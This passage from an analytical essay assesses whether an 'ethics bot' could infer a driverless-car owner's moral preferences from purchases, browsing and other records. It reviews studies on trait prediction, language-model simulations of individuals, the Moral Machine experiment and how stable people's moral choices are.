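| Concern for purity | not tested | 67% |
| Concern for authority | not tested | 66% |
| Concern for loyalty | not tested | 63% |
| Concern about care and harm | not tested | 62% |
| Concern for fairness | not tested | 58% |
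| Schwartz's general values | not tested | about 60% |

Care and fairness seem most likely to matter when a car passes a cyclist, but the program predicted these two concerns worst. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUC of 62 per cent for care means the program would place about 59 per cent of people on the correct side of the median, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The records would reveal the owner's gender, and perhaps her religion or sexual orientation, far more reliably than her sense of fairness.

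Party is also harder to predict than the Facebook result suggests. Kalimeri and colleagues reached 70 per cent from browsing, and they report that Youyou and colleagues got only 63 per cent for political orientation from Likes. Kosinski and colleagues took political views from users' profiles, where fewer than 10,000 volunteers had stated them. People who state their politics on a profile may be easier to classify than those who don't.

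Politics and religion may also explain much of the success in predicting moral foundations. The *Huffington Post*, Fox News and Bible apps were among the most informative sites and apps. A few were more directly related to the moral concern they predicted, such as an animal-rescue site that indicated care. A program that mostly detects people's political side will give the same moral profile to people on that side who disagree with each other, and those are the disagreements a car has to account for.

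Kalimeri and colleagues suggest reasons to expect better results from better data. They stored only the names of websites, so a visit to Wikipedia looked the same whatever the person read there. They also think that people express moral concerns mainly in words and on particular occasions, which a log of sites would miss. However, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in 2014, used people's writing on social media and did no better on Schwartz's values, with AUCs between 56 and 61 per cent. Programs could do much less with text then than they can now.

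### What bank records add

The study by Gladstone and colleagues comes closest to the Etzionis' example, which relies mostly on purchases. They studied 2,193 users of a British money-management app who answered a short survey and agreed to share their transactions. The app combined each person's bank accounts and credit cards, giving the researchers about two million records over twelve months. They calculated what share of each person's spending went to each of 279 categories, and grouped the shops into 34 themes such as fast food and coffee shops.

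The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the five personality traits, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences between people. The survey measured each trait with just two questions, so some of the error came from the questionnaire, but correcting for this raised the average only to 0.21. The correlation for materialism was higher, at 0.33. One of the three questions used to measure it asked whether people liked a lot of luxury in their lives, so it isn't surprising that spending on jewellery helped to predict the answer.

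Agreeableness, which covers sympathy and warmth, seems the most relevant of the five traits to how a driver treats strangers. People who spent a larger share on donations tended to be more agreeable, but a model given only a person's age and gender predicted agreeableness better than the model given a full year of spending. A bot that used purchases to find considerate owners might therefore do worse than one that used only the age and gender on their driving licences.

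Spending predicted personality less accurately than Facebook Likes did. Gladstone and colleagues suggest this is because Likes are mostly identity claims, which people make to show others who they are, while bank transactions are mostly behavioural residues, which people leave behind without meaning to. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and questionnaires, and household bills add noise to spending data.

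If the explanation is right, it weakens the Etzionis' case for trusting records over questionnaires, because the more informative records appear to be those in which people profess something. Memberships may therefore be more informative than purchases, since joining a group can also be a public statement, but none of these studies tested memberships separately.

### What language models have added

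Training gives language models a great deal of general knowledge about people, so they don't have to learn every connection between a record and a trait from scratch. Researchers can give a model information about one person and have it answer questions as that person would. Some call the result a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built such simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours about their life, work, family and views on social issues. They also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent their own answers were. A 2026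 revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. When the model predicted an answer, the researchers withheld the person's reply to that question and removed questions that overlapped too closely with others.

| Information used to predict a person's survey answers | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| None: always choose the most common answer | 59.3% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
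| Demographics, such as age, race and political orientation | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using only what people had reported about themselves in the interview and surveys, the language model closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Park and colleagues did slightly better, at 75.2 per cent, when they trained a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the same questions.

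Results like these can sound more impressive when researchers report them relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), for instance, cites a figure of 85 per cent for simulations based on interviews. On Park and colleagues' current numbers, always choosing the most common answer would score 75 per cent on that scale. The European study uses no interviews or individual records. It estimates how answers are distributed across a population, which a program can do well without knowing what any particular person thinks.

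Park and colleagues' best simulations also relied on direct evidence, long interviews in which people described themselves and explained their opinions. The transcripts directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. None of the simulations used purchases or browsing. The one based on demographics, the kind of information a data broker could easily supply, was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. A bot that could read its owner's messages might come closer to the interview result, since people explain themselves in messages too. But it would be learning largely from what the owner says about herself, the kind of evidence the Etzionis distrust.

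When the language model had little information about a person, it tended to simulate a generic one, a problem Peng and colleagues had also found in an earlier study. The demographic simulation agreed with a generic simulation, which had no personal information, 75 per cent of the time and with the real person only 61 per cent of the time. The simulation that used the interview and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time.

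The language model also exaggerated the correlations between people's opinions. The average strength of the correlation between answers to two different survey questions was 0.12 among the real participants, but 0.36 in the demographic simulation and still 0.21 with the interview and surveys. This is a particular danger for an ethics bot, which has to infer one attitude from evidence about another. A bot with this bias would too readily infer that someone who buys recycled paper also wants to protect pedestrians.

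The games are the part of the study most like the decisions a car faces. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives money and decides how much of it to give to someone else. Other games measured trust, cooperation and contributions to a shared pot. In all of them, players weigh their own gain against other people's, much as a car's lane position trades its owner's safety against a cyclist's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 when it was given demographics and 0.29 when it was given the two-hour interview and the surveys combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The interview and surveys therefore did not help the model predict how a particular person would treat others when their own money was at stake.

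Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. If so, the games don't prove that the model was wrong about what people thought was right, because a player may keep the money and believe she should have shared it. The games still cast doubt on whether a general description of someone will show how she weighs her own interests against a stranger's.

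### Whether thousands of weak cues add up

The Etzionis propose that the ethics bot use thousands of items per person, not just a hybrid car or a single donation. In principle, many weak cues can produce an accurate estimate, but the accuracy depends on how much the cues overlap.

Suppose every cue correlates at 0.1 with some value, and the bot takes the average of *n* cues. If any two cues correlate with each other at *c*, the average correlates with the value at

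0.1 × √*n* ÷ √(1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

If the cues have nothing in common except the value itself, *c* is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. A hundred cues then give a correlation of 0.71, and a thousand give 0.95. But income, age, family size and the local shops also make purchases correlate with one another. If these raise *c* to 0.1, a hundred cues give 0.30, a thousand give 0.31, and no number of cues can give more than 0.32.

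Most of the evidence shows that the gains from more data about a person level off early. Kosinski and colleagues found that even one random Like improved some predictions, but each further Like added less. In Gladstone and colleagues' data, the average correlation across all the traits was 0.15 with one month of spending and 0.19 with either six months or a full year. Among the heaviest internet users in Kalimeri and colleagues' study, accuracy changed little once the program had each person's 40 or so most visited sites. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each transcript from their long interviews, the share of survey answers predicted correctly fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

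The defender has better support for combining different kinds of records, which should overlap less than additional records of the same kind. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a 2020 meta-analysis by Marengo and Montag, in which predictions of personality from digital traces correlated at about 0.3 with measured scores. The predictions improved when researchers combined several types of trace and added demographics. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar gain for income. Among 2,623 Americans, predictions from Likes and status updates correlated with income at up to 0.43, and adding demographic facts raised the maximum to 0.49.

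Those gains concern personality and income, however. When Kalimeri and colleagues combined phone browsing with app use, their predictions of moral concerns and values barely changed. They had only two kinds of record from one month, so a bot with purchases, messages and location history might do better. To test this, researchers would have to compare the bot's predictions with what the same people say they think is right. They would also have to ask about risk to other people, because a bot could predict its owner's politics and religion well and still be no use in predicting how the owner wants to pass a cyclist.

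## Whether general values predict what a person wants a car to do

Even with an exact account of its owner's values, a bot would have to predict what she wants her car to do. The best-known data on such preferences come from the Moral Machine website. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Almost half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves, including their politics and religion, so the data show how well such facts predict a person's decisions.

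### What the Moral Machine asked

In every dilemma, a driverless car's brakes have failed. The car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor chooses the outcome. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a boy, an elderly woman, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog.

A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve focus on six attributes, two dilemmas for each, and the other is random. The six attributes are the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status and number, and whether they are people or pets. Three more attributes vary throughout the session: whether a group is in the car or on the crossing, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare a group.

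Awad and colleagues calculated how much each of these nine attributes changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the dilemmas. The younger group's chance was 49 percentage points higher than the older group's. Visitors always spared exactly one group, so they spared the younger one about 74.5 per cent of the time. The other strong preferences were for sparing people over pets and more people over fewer. The weakest was for letting the car stay on course, which visitors chose 53 per cent of the time, a difference of 6 points.

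The choice between sparing passengers and sparing pedestrians is the closest to everyday risk decisions, since passing a cyclist also involves trading risk between people inside and outside the car. Visitors favoured pedestrians, but this was the second weakest of the nine preferences. A default that protects pedestrians would go against a large share of visitors' choices, so personal information could help more here than in the choice between young and old.

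The experiment tests the ethics bot only indirectly, because the Etzionis would leave unavoidable-harm dilemmas to chance. It also presented every death as certain, whereas a car passing a cyclist poses only a small risk. But if a person's general outlook strongly shaped her views on driverless cars, some sign of this should appear in so many answers.

### How much personal characteristics mattered

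The survey covered age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and 492,921 visitors completed it. For each attribute, Awad and colleagues ran a regression on all six characteristics, which estimates the effect of each one while holding the others constant. Every effect was below 0.1. Among the most notable, men were less inclined than women to spare female characters, by 0.06, and more religious visitors were more inclined to spare people over pets, by 0.09 for each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of religiosity. The published paper gives these figures as 0.06% and 0.09%, but because the outcome was coded as 0 or 1, they are probably 6 and 9 percentage points, which is also the reading more favourable to the bot. Both are small beside the 49-point preference for the young.

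Awad and colleagues also compared visitors at opposite ends of each scale, such as the most conservative and most progressive quarters, or people earning under $10,000 and over $80,000 a year. Every subgroup leaned the same way on all nine attributes. Men, for example, preferred to spare women, though less strongly than women did.

This matters because the car has to pick one outcome. In an invented example, women spare the female group in 60 per cent of their choices and men in 54 per cent. Knowing the owner's sex should change how confident the bot is, but its best guess is the same for both sexes, so it is right no more often than a bot that knows nothing about the owner. Politics and religion are no more useful if the bot considers them one at a time and the groups the car must choose between differ in only one respect. A few percentage points could change the bot's best guess in a closer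 case, such as a choice between one child crossing against the lights and two elderly people crossing legally. Even then, the new guess would be right only slightly more than half the time.

People still disagree. About a quarter of the choices spared the older group, presumably in part because some visitors reject the preference for youth and others cared more about who was crossing legally. But the six characteristics do little to identify the people who disagree.

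Moral values might predict these choices better than politics and religion, which are only rough substitutes for them. The survey did not directly measure concern for fairness or care, but it did include sliders on which visitors could state how much each of the nine attributes mattered to them. Awad and colleagues did not analyse the slider answers in the paper. Comparing them with the same visitors' choices would show how well a person's general principles predict decisions in particular cases.

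The visitors were also volunteers, mostly men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college, and a more varied group might show larger differences. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the country's population by age, sex, income and education, the direction and order of the preferences stayed the same, except for the choice between passengers and pedestrians. This slightly supports the case for the bot, because the preference most relevant to ordinary driving was also the one most sensitive to who answered.

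People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. Bigman and Gray, in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's trolley-style format produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. In several studies with a revised format, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore sex, age and status. Bigman and Gray connect this answer to a general desire for equality, so in this case a general value seems to predict what people want from a car. But if nearly everyone wants equal treatment, a manufacturer can provide it without looking at anybody's records.

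### Why country differences look larger

A person's country was more informative. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America. The preference for sparing people over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster.

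Some national characteristics predicted these differences fairly well. People in countries with more individualistic cultures had stronger preferences for sparing the young (a correlation of 0.43) and for sparing more people (0.5). People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly (0.41).

These correlations are between national averages, in which most of the differences between individuals cancel out. Suppose differences between countries account for 4 per cent of the variation in people's views. A national measure that correlates at 0.5 with the country averages will then correlate with individuals' views at only 0.5 × √0.04, or 0.1. A car can in any case identify the country it is in without data on its owner's purchases.

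### When a language model plays the owner

An ethics bot could describe its owner to a language model and ask what she would want the car to do. Researchers call such a description a persona. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, using three models and 14 personas, such as a woman, a conservative or a person with a PhD. They had the models judge 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas and compared each persona's answers with those of the matching group of human visitors to the Moral Machine website.

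They calculated the effect of each of the nine attributes on the model's choices and on the human group's, squared the nine differences, added them up and took the square root to get a distance. A distance of 0 would be a perfect match. If the differences were all the same size, a distance of 0.9 would mean the model differed from the human group by 0.3, or 30 percentage points, on every attribute.

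| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with all visitors) | 0.85 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Conservative | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| Progressive | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Woman | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| Man | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1.28 |
| Older person | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| Younger person | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.32 |

With 13 of the 14 personas, GPT-3.5 matched the corresponding group more closely than it had matched the general public without a persona. GPT-4o without a persona matched the public more closely than GPT-3.5 did, but with 8 of the 14 personas it matched the corresponding group less closely than it had matched the public. Its poorest match was with progressives.

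The reason seems to be that GPT-4o greatly exaggerates the effect of politics. Among human visitors, conservatives and progressives gave similar answers, and the largest differences were between age groups and between the sexes. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart and differed most on social status. The conservative persona favoured high-status characters, and the progressive one favoured low-status characters. Progressive visitors, like every other human group, leaned towards high-status characters. A bot could therefore identify its owner's politics correctly, use GPT-4o to predict what she would want, and get an answer that most people with her politics would reject.

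*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) describes a similar pattern in everyday moral dilemmas unrelated to driving. Of the traits the researchers varied, political ideology and personality influenced the models' judgements most strongly and consistently. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones to care and fairness. This partly reflects research on real people. The mistake is to assume that general differences between conservatives and liberals also appear in their views about cars. This resembles the exaggerated correlations between opinions that Park and colleagues found in their simulations.

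Kim and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may exaggerate less. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) includes models that reason at length before answering, but it compares them with the average of all human visitors, so it cannot show whether newer models represent different kinds of people better.

Values may also matter for only some questions about cars. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on economic games, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to balance its payoff against what would happen if everyone acted the same way. When given car dilemmas, both versions endorsed saving more lives, but only the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car that saves the greater number when its family would be at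 risk. If people are at all like this, an owner's selfishness would help to predict which car she buys but not what she thinks cars in general ought to do.

In the experiment, both versions applied the values they had learned in the games to the car dilemmas, as the Etzionis expect people to do. But Lu and colleagues had trained each version on a single rule for valuing outcomes, and people may not have such a rule.

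### Matching a group and predicting a person

A model can reproduce the overall split in a group's answers perfectly and still be poor at predicting what individual members want. If 75 of 100 owners want the car to spare the younger group and 25 do not, a bot that assumes everybody wants to spare the young is right about 75 owners. Another bot might assign that view to 75 owners at random and the opposite view to the other 25. It would reproduce the split exactly but be right about only 62.5 owners on average (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). A comparison with group averages would favour the second bot, although the first matches what more owners want.

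Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied a medical choice where this kind of disagreement is easy to see. People read about 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and decided which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. About 17 per cent of their decisions went against the majority's choice. Someone who always guessed the majority's choice would therefore have predicted about 83 per cent of decisions correctly without knowing anything about the people making them.

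When Dickerson and colleagues put the same pairs to eight language models 60 times each, the models departed from their usual answers in only 0.2 to 6 per cent of cases. Further training on a small set of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to the population's and increased the indecision they expressed. Such training is useful for representing public opinion, but an ethics bot has to identify which owners are in the 17 per cent.

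### What happens when the links combine

Suppose, for illustration, that a score from the owner's records correlates at 0.3 with one of her values, and that the value correlates at 0.2 with a driving choice. The first figure is generous, because 0.3 is typical for predicting personality, and programs are worse at inferring moral concerns. The second is about as strong as the link between religiosity and sparing people over pets, on the larger reading of that result. If the records carry no other information about the choice, the score correlates with the choice at 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06.

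To see how often the bot would be right, suppose that both the score and the strength of the owner's preference follow bell curves, and that the bot only has to say whether she is above or below the median. The share it gets right is

½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from geometry. An owner's preference can be written as *r* times her score plus √(1 − *r*²) times an independent random part. If each owner is a point on a plane, with her score on one axis and the random part on the other, the points scatter equally in every direction around the centre. The bot is right about the owners in two opposite wedges of the plane, whose angles add up to π + 2 arcsin(*r*). Dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

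| Correlation with the driving choice | Share of owners placed on the correct side of the median |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.06 | 51.9% |
| 0.2 | 56.4% |
| 0.3 | 59.7% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.7% |

With a correlation of 0.06, the bot would be right for 519 out of 1,000 owners, compared with 500 for a coin toss. If the records had correlated with the driving choice itself at 0.3, the bot would have been right for 597.

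Using several values would help somewhat. Four uncorrelated values, each contributing a correlation of 0.06, would together give 0.12, because the squares of the correlations add up. That corresponds to 53.8 per cent. Real values overlap, so the gain would usually be smaller.

A median split also favors the bot, because the best rule without any records is right only half the time. If three-quarters of owners want the same thing, the bot should depart from the majority's choice only when it has evidence that an owner probably belongs to the other quarter. With a correlation of 0.06, her score would have to be more than 11 standard deviations from the average, which will never happen. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have to be about 2.2 standard deviations away, which is true of roughly 12 owners in 1,000, and the bot's best guess for everyone else would be the majority's choice.

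### Training on driving choices directly

A program trained directly on people's driving preferences could do better than the product of 0.3 and 0.2, because it would not have to infer their values first. People who buy bicycle lights, for example, may want cars to leave cyclists more room whatever their general values are.

To learn to predict driving preferences from personal records, a program would need both from the same people. Existing data sets tend to have one or the other. Kosinski and colleagues had their volunteers' Facebook Likes but did not ask them how a car should pass a cyclist. Awad and colleagues had crash decisions from far more people, but only six facts about each person, and none of their dilemmas involved small risks.

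Asking the right questions is harder than finding enough participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,200 people, and a program that had to find useful patterns among thousands of purchases would need many more. Companies that hold purchase records could recruit them. Each participant would have to make several choices about speed, gaps and lane position, with the risks to each party stated, because a single answer might reflect a misreading or a passing mood. A Moral Machine session has only two dilemmas that focus on age, which is enough to measure the preferences of a large population but not those of one visitor.

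Researchers would then have to test the program on people whose answers it had not seen, including people unlike the volunteers who agree to share their bank records. It would have to be more accurate than both always guessing the most common answer and a simple model that uses only age and sex.

### Whether people carry the same values everywhere

The Etzionis expect people to bring the same basic values to different pursuits. Psychologists have spent about a century studying the closely related question of whether people behave consistently across situations. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in settings including the classroom, the home and games. A child who cheated in one setting was only somewhat more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between different tests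 was about 0.2. Walter Mischel reviewed decades of further research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and concluded that correlations between personality measures and behaviour in a particular situation rarely exceed about 0.3.

These findings concern conduct, so they do not directly refute the Etzionis' claim about values. A boy who copies answers in arithmetic but would never steal a coin may have consistent values if he thinks copying is trivial and stealing is serious. But the bot also relies on records of conduct. If it inferred from the copied answers that the boy cared little about honesty, it would predict his behaviour around money badly, even if his values were consistent.

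Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that researchers had relied too much on single acts, which, like answers to single exam questions, are strongly affected by luck and circumstance. When Epstein averaged people's behaviour and feelings over many days, the averages were much more stable than measurements from any single day. His argument supports the Etzionis' plan to use thousands of items, since one odd purchase would hardly affect the total.

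How much averaging helps depends on what the bot has to predict. Suppose any two of a person's acts correlate at 0.2. The average of 25 acts then correlates at 0.86 with the average of 25 others, so the bot could describe the person's general tendency well. But the same average correlates at only 0.42 with one new act, and averaging an unlimited number of acts would raise this to no more than √0.2, or 0.45. Averaging evens out the circumstances particular to each past act, but the new act still depends partly on its own circumstances. At 0.45, the bot would place about 65 per cent of people on the correct side of the median for that act.

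That calculation assumes the new act is as closely related to the old ones as they are to each other. Epstein's averages over many days show that people are consistent over time, but consistency between shopping and driving is harder. Suppose each purchase correlates at 0.2 with other purchases but at only 0.05 with a particular driving preference. A longer purchase history would give the bot a more precise picture of her shopping habits, but averaging could not raise the correlation with the driving preference above 0.05 ÷ √0.2, or 0.11. Predictions with that correlation would be right for about 54 per cent of people.

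The defender can answer that a car makes thousands of passes, so the bot should predict the owner's average preference rather than her view of each pass. If her driving preferences also correlate with each other at 0.2, averaging over many purchases and many driving preferences could raise the correlation between the two from 0.05 to as much as 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 0.25. The bot might then weakly predict whether she wants a more cautious car than other people do. But a general level of caution would not determine where the car should pass a cyclist when moving away from him brings it closer to oncoming traffic.

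## Whether a person has a settled ethical view to infer

An owner may do one thing, recommend another and want a third, and she may answer the same question differently next week. The calculations so far have left this out by treating her preference as fixed. Anyone measuring a bot's accuracy has to decide whether it should predict what she does, recommends or wants, and check that this is definite enough to predict.

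### Four possible targets

The Etzionis describe a golfer who claims to attend church regularly but often plays during services. His example shows that one person can give different answers in words and in actions. The table lists him alongside a hypothetical driver who follows other cars too closely.

| Target | The golfer | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Plays golf during services | Leaves a gap of 0.9 seconds |
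| What the person says | He attends regularly | Everyone should leave two seconds |
| What the person would want for themselves | Perhaps a free Sunday morning | Perhaps a car that lets nobody cut in |
| What the person would endorse after reflection | Perhaps that he ought to go, perhaps that he no longer believes | Perhaps two seconds, once she has seen how far a car travels while braking |

The records settle only the first row, which was enough to catch the golfer out because his claim was about his own conduct.

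An ethical view is closest to the last row, and what the person says is evidence of it. But the last row is also the hardest to observe. It depends on what the person learns and how long they think, and two sensible ways of reflecting might lead to different conclusions. Conduct is much easier to record, so the makers of a bot would be tempted to treat it as the target.

### Approving of one car and buying another

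The driverless cars people judge to be moral can differ sharply from the ones they want to own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The participants' median rating of how cars ought to work was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

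The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with another passenger. On average, they rated the sacrifice as moral even when that passenger was a family member, though less so than when they imagined riding alone. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make this sacrifice was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points between different programs for the car. They gave a program that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, but only 33 for how willing they were to buy a car that used it.

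These answers could be consistent, because someone may favour a sacrifice that everybody makes but refuse to make it alone, much as people can support higher taxes without sending the government extra money. The last two surveys suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Among 376 people, average support for a law requiring such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario. Among another 393, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

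An ethics bot would have to pick one of these answers. In the earlier example of passing a cyclist, the car should choose position A, close to the cyclist, only if the owner gives her own risk more than 1.5 times the weight of his. She may believe that both risks matter equally and still want a car that gives hers double weight. The car should then choose position B if it follows her ethical view, but position A if it follows her preference as a customer. The Etzionis want the bot to learn moral preferences and to learn them from acts, but those aims conflict in this case.

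Bonnefon and colleagues asked about imagined purchases and scenarios in which deaths were certain. They warn that the gap between the car people call moral and the car they would buy reflects public feeling when the issue was very new, and may not last. Still, an owner who got the car she called moral might well override it or sell it.

People's behaviour in a simulator is different again. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), 189 people drove in virtual reality and chose between two lanes with people standing in them. When one lane held one adult and the other held two, only 7 participants drove into the pair. In other trials, one lane ended in a chasm, and participants could spare the group in the other lane only by driving over the edge. About half consistently did so even for the smallest group. The model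 that best fitted the overall pattern was one in which people switch to self-sacrifice once the group reaches five.

People's choices in the driving simulation look more like what Bonnefon and colleagues' participants called moral than what they wanted to buy. But driving over a virtual cliff does the driver no harm, so choosing to do it may be closer to stating a view than to acting on one. Some of the simulator's drivers also said afterwards that the car had been too slow to kill anyone, and one had driven into the group for that reason, so software that inferred selfishness from his choice would have been wrong.

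### How the question changes the answer

A person's answer can depend on which options a question offers. Bigman and Gray, whose participants mostly wanted cars to ignore personal characteristics, randomly divided 2,352 British and American adults into two groups. In the group that could only choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent chose women. In the group that could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so. If the groups were comparable, at least 85.6 per cent of people would choose to save women when given two options and to treat both equally when given three.

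The answers are compatible, because someone may prefer that the car ignore sex altogether and favor saving women only as a second choice. But a bot given only the forced choices would wrongly infer that the person favors saving women on principle.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, object that the options for saving one group mentioned killing the other, while the option of equal treatment did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare pedestrians who were obeying the law, although 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore sex. Paulo and co-authors, including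 Bigman, point out that people who choose equality may mean different things by it. One person might want the car to ignore everybody's age, and another might want it to draw lots.

Awad and colleagues also released answers that the original paper left out, in which Moral Machine visitors used sliders to state their general preferences. The website set each slider to a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their choices, and then let them move it. An ethics bot would do something similar on a larger scale, but with much weaker evidence, such as receipts. More than 99 per cent of the visitors who saw the page moved at least one of the nine sliders.

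That figure overstates the failure, since a slight adjustment to one slider counts as a move and the estimates came from only 13 dilemmas. The sliders generally confirmed the strong preferences for sparing people over pets, larger groups, the young and pedestrians who crossed legally, but not the preference for high-status characters. Visitors had favoured those characters in the dilemmas, yet their most common slider answer was to treat everyone the same. Awad and colleagues think the choices may show a bias that people would be unhappy for a car to act on. They also leave open whether the different methods measure one stable set of preferences or "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified".

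People may also answer for society when a researcher wants their own opinion. *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) surveyed 529 people, mostly students at universities in seven countries. Participants gave one to five stars to a driver's decisions in 15 unavoidable crashes. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants told the driver was human and those told it was an AI. Each participant then rated a statement that it was acceptable for experienced drivers, or for autonomous cars, to make ethical decisions. On this direct question, the statement about cars scored 0.66 stars lower.

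The direct question had three versions. With the plain wording, the gap between cars and human drivers was 0.80 stars. The gap shrank to about 0.38 stars when participants were told to give their personal opinion regardless of what society might think. When they were told to report society's opinion, the gap was almost the same as with the plain wording, so people who were simply asked for their view seem to have largely reported society's.

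Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that indirect questions measure personal preferences better, which would support the case for the ethics bot. However, their indirect and direct questions were about different things. A person can agree with a machine's decision and still object to machines making such decisions. The gap that remained in the personal version may be an opinion that the star ratings could not measure.

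### Asking the same question again

People do not always repeat their answers, even when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session, with the positions of the patients and the order of the facts shuffled.

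People gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the three easy pairs and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three contested pairs. The lowest possible figure on this measure is 50 per cent. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. The researchers discarded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check, and people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. They changed their answers most when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Some may have been indifferent, in which case they had a steady view that favoured neither patient. An owner could likewise be indifferent between two lane positions, even though the choice matters to the cyclist.

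Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. The real difference is probably larger than six points, because each single-session model had far less data than the models used to compare different people. Even when simulated participants followed a fixed rule, two models of the same participant agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs.

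*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in a larger study of 404 people, who chose which of two patients should get a kidney over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when some facts favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

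Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and fitted session models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with time after training.

The reasons people changed are less clear. Some relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that these explanations can't be told apart from people's choices alone. The Etzionis propose that the bot update itself at regular intervals, which assumes the latest evidence is the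 best.

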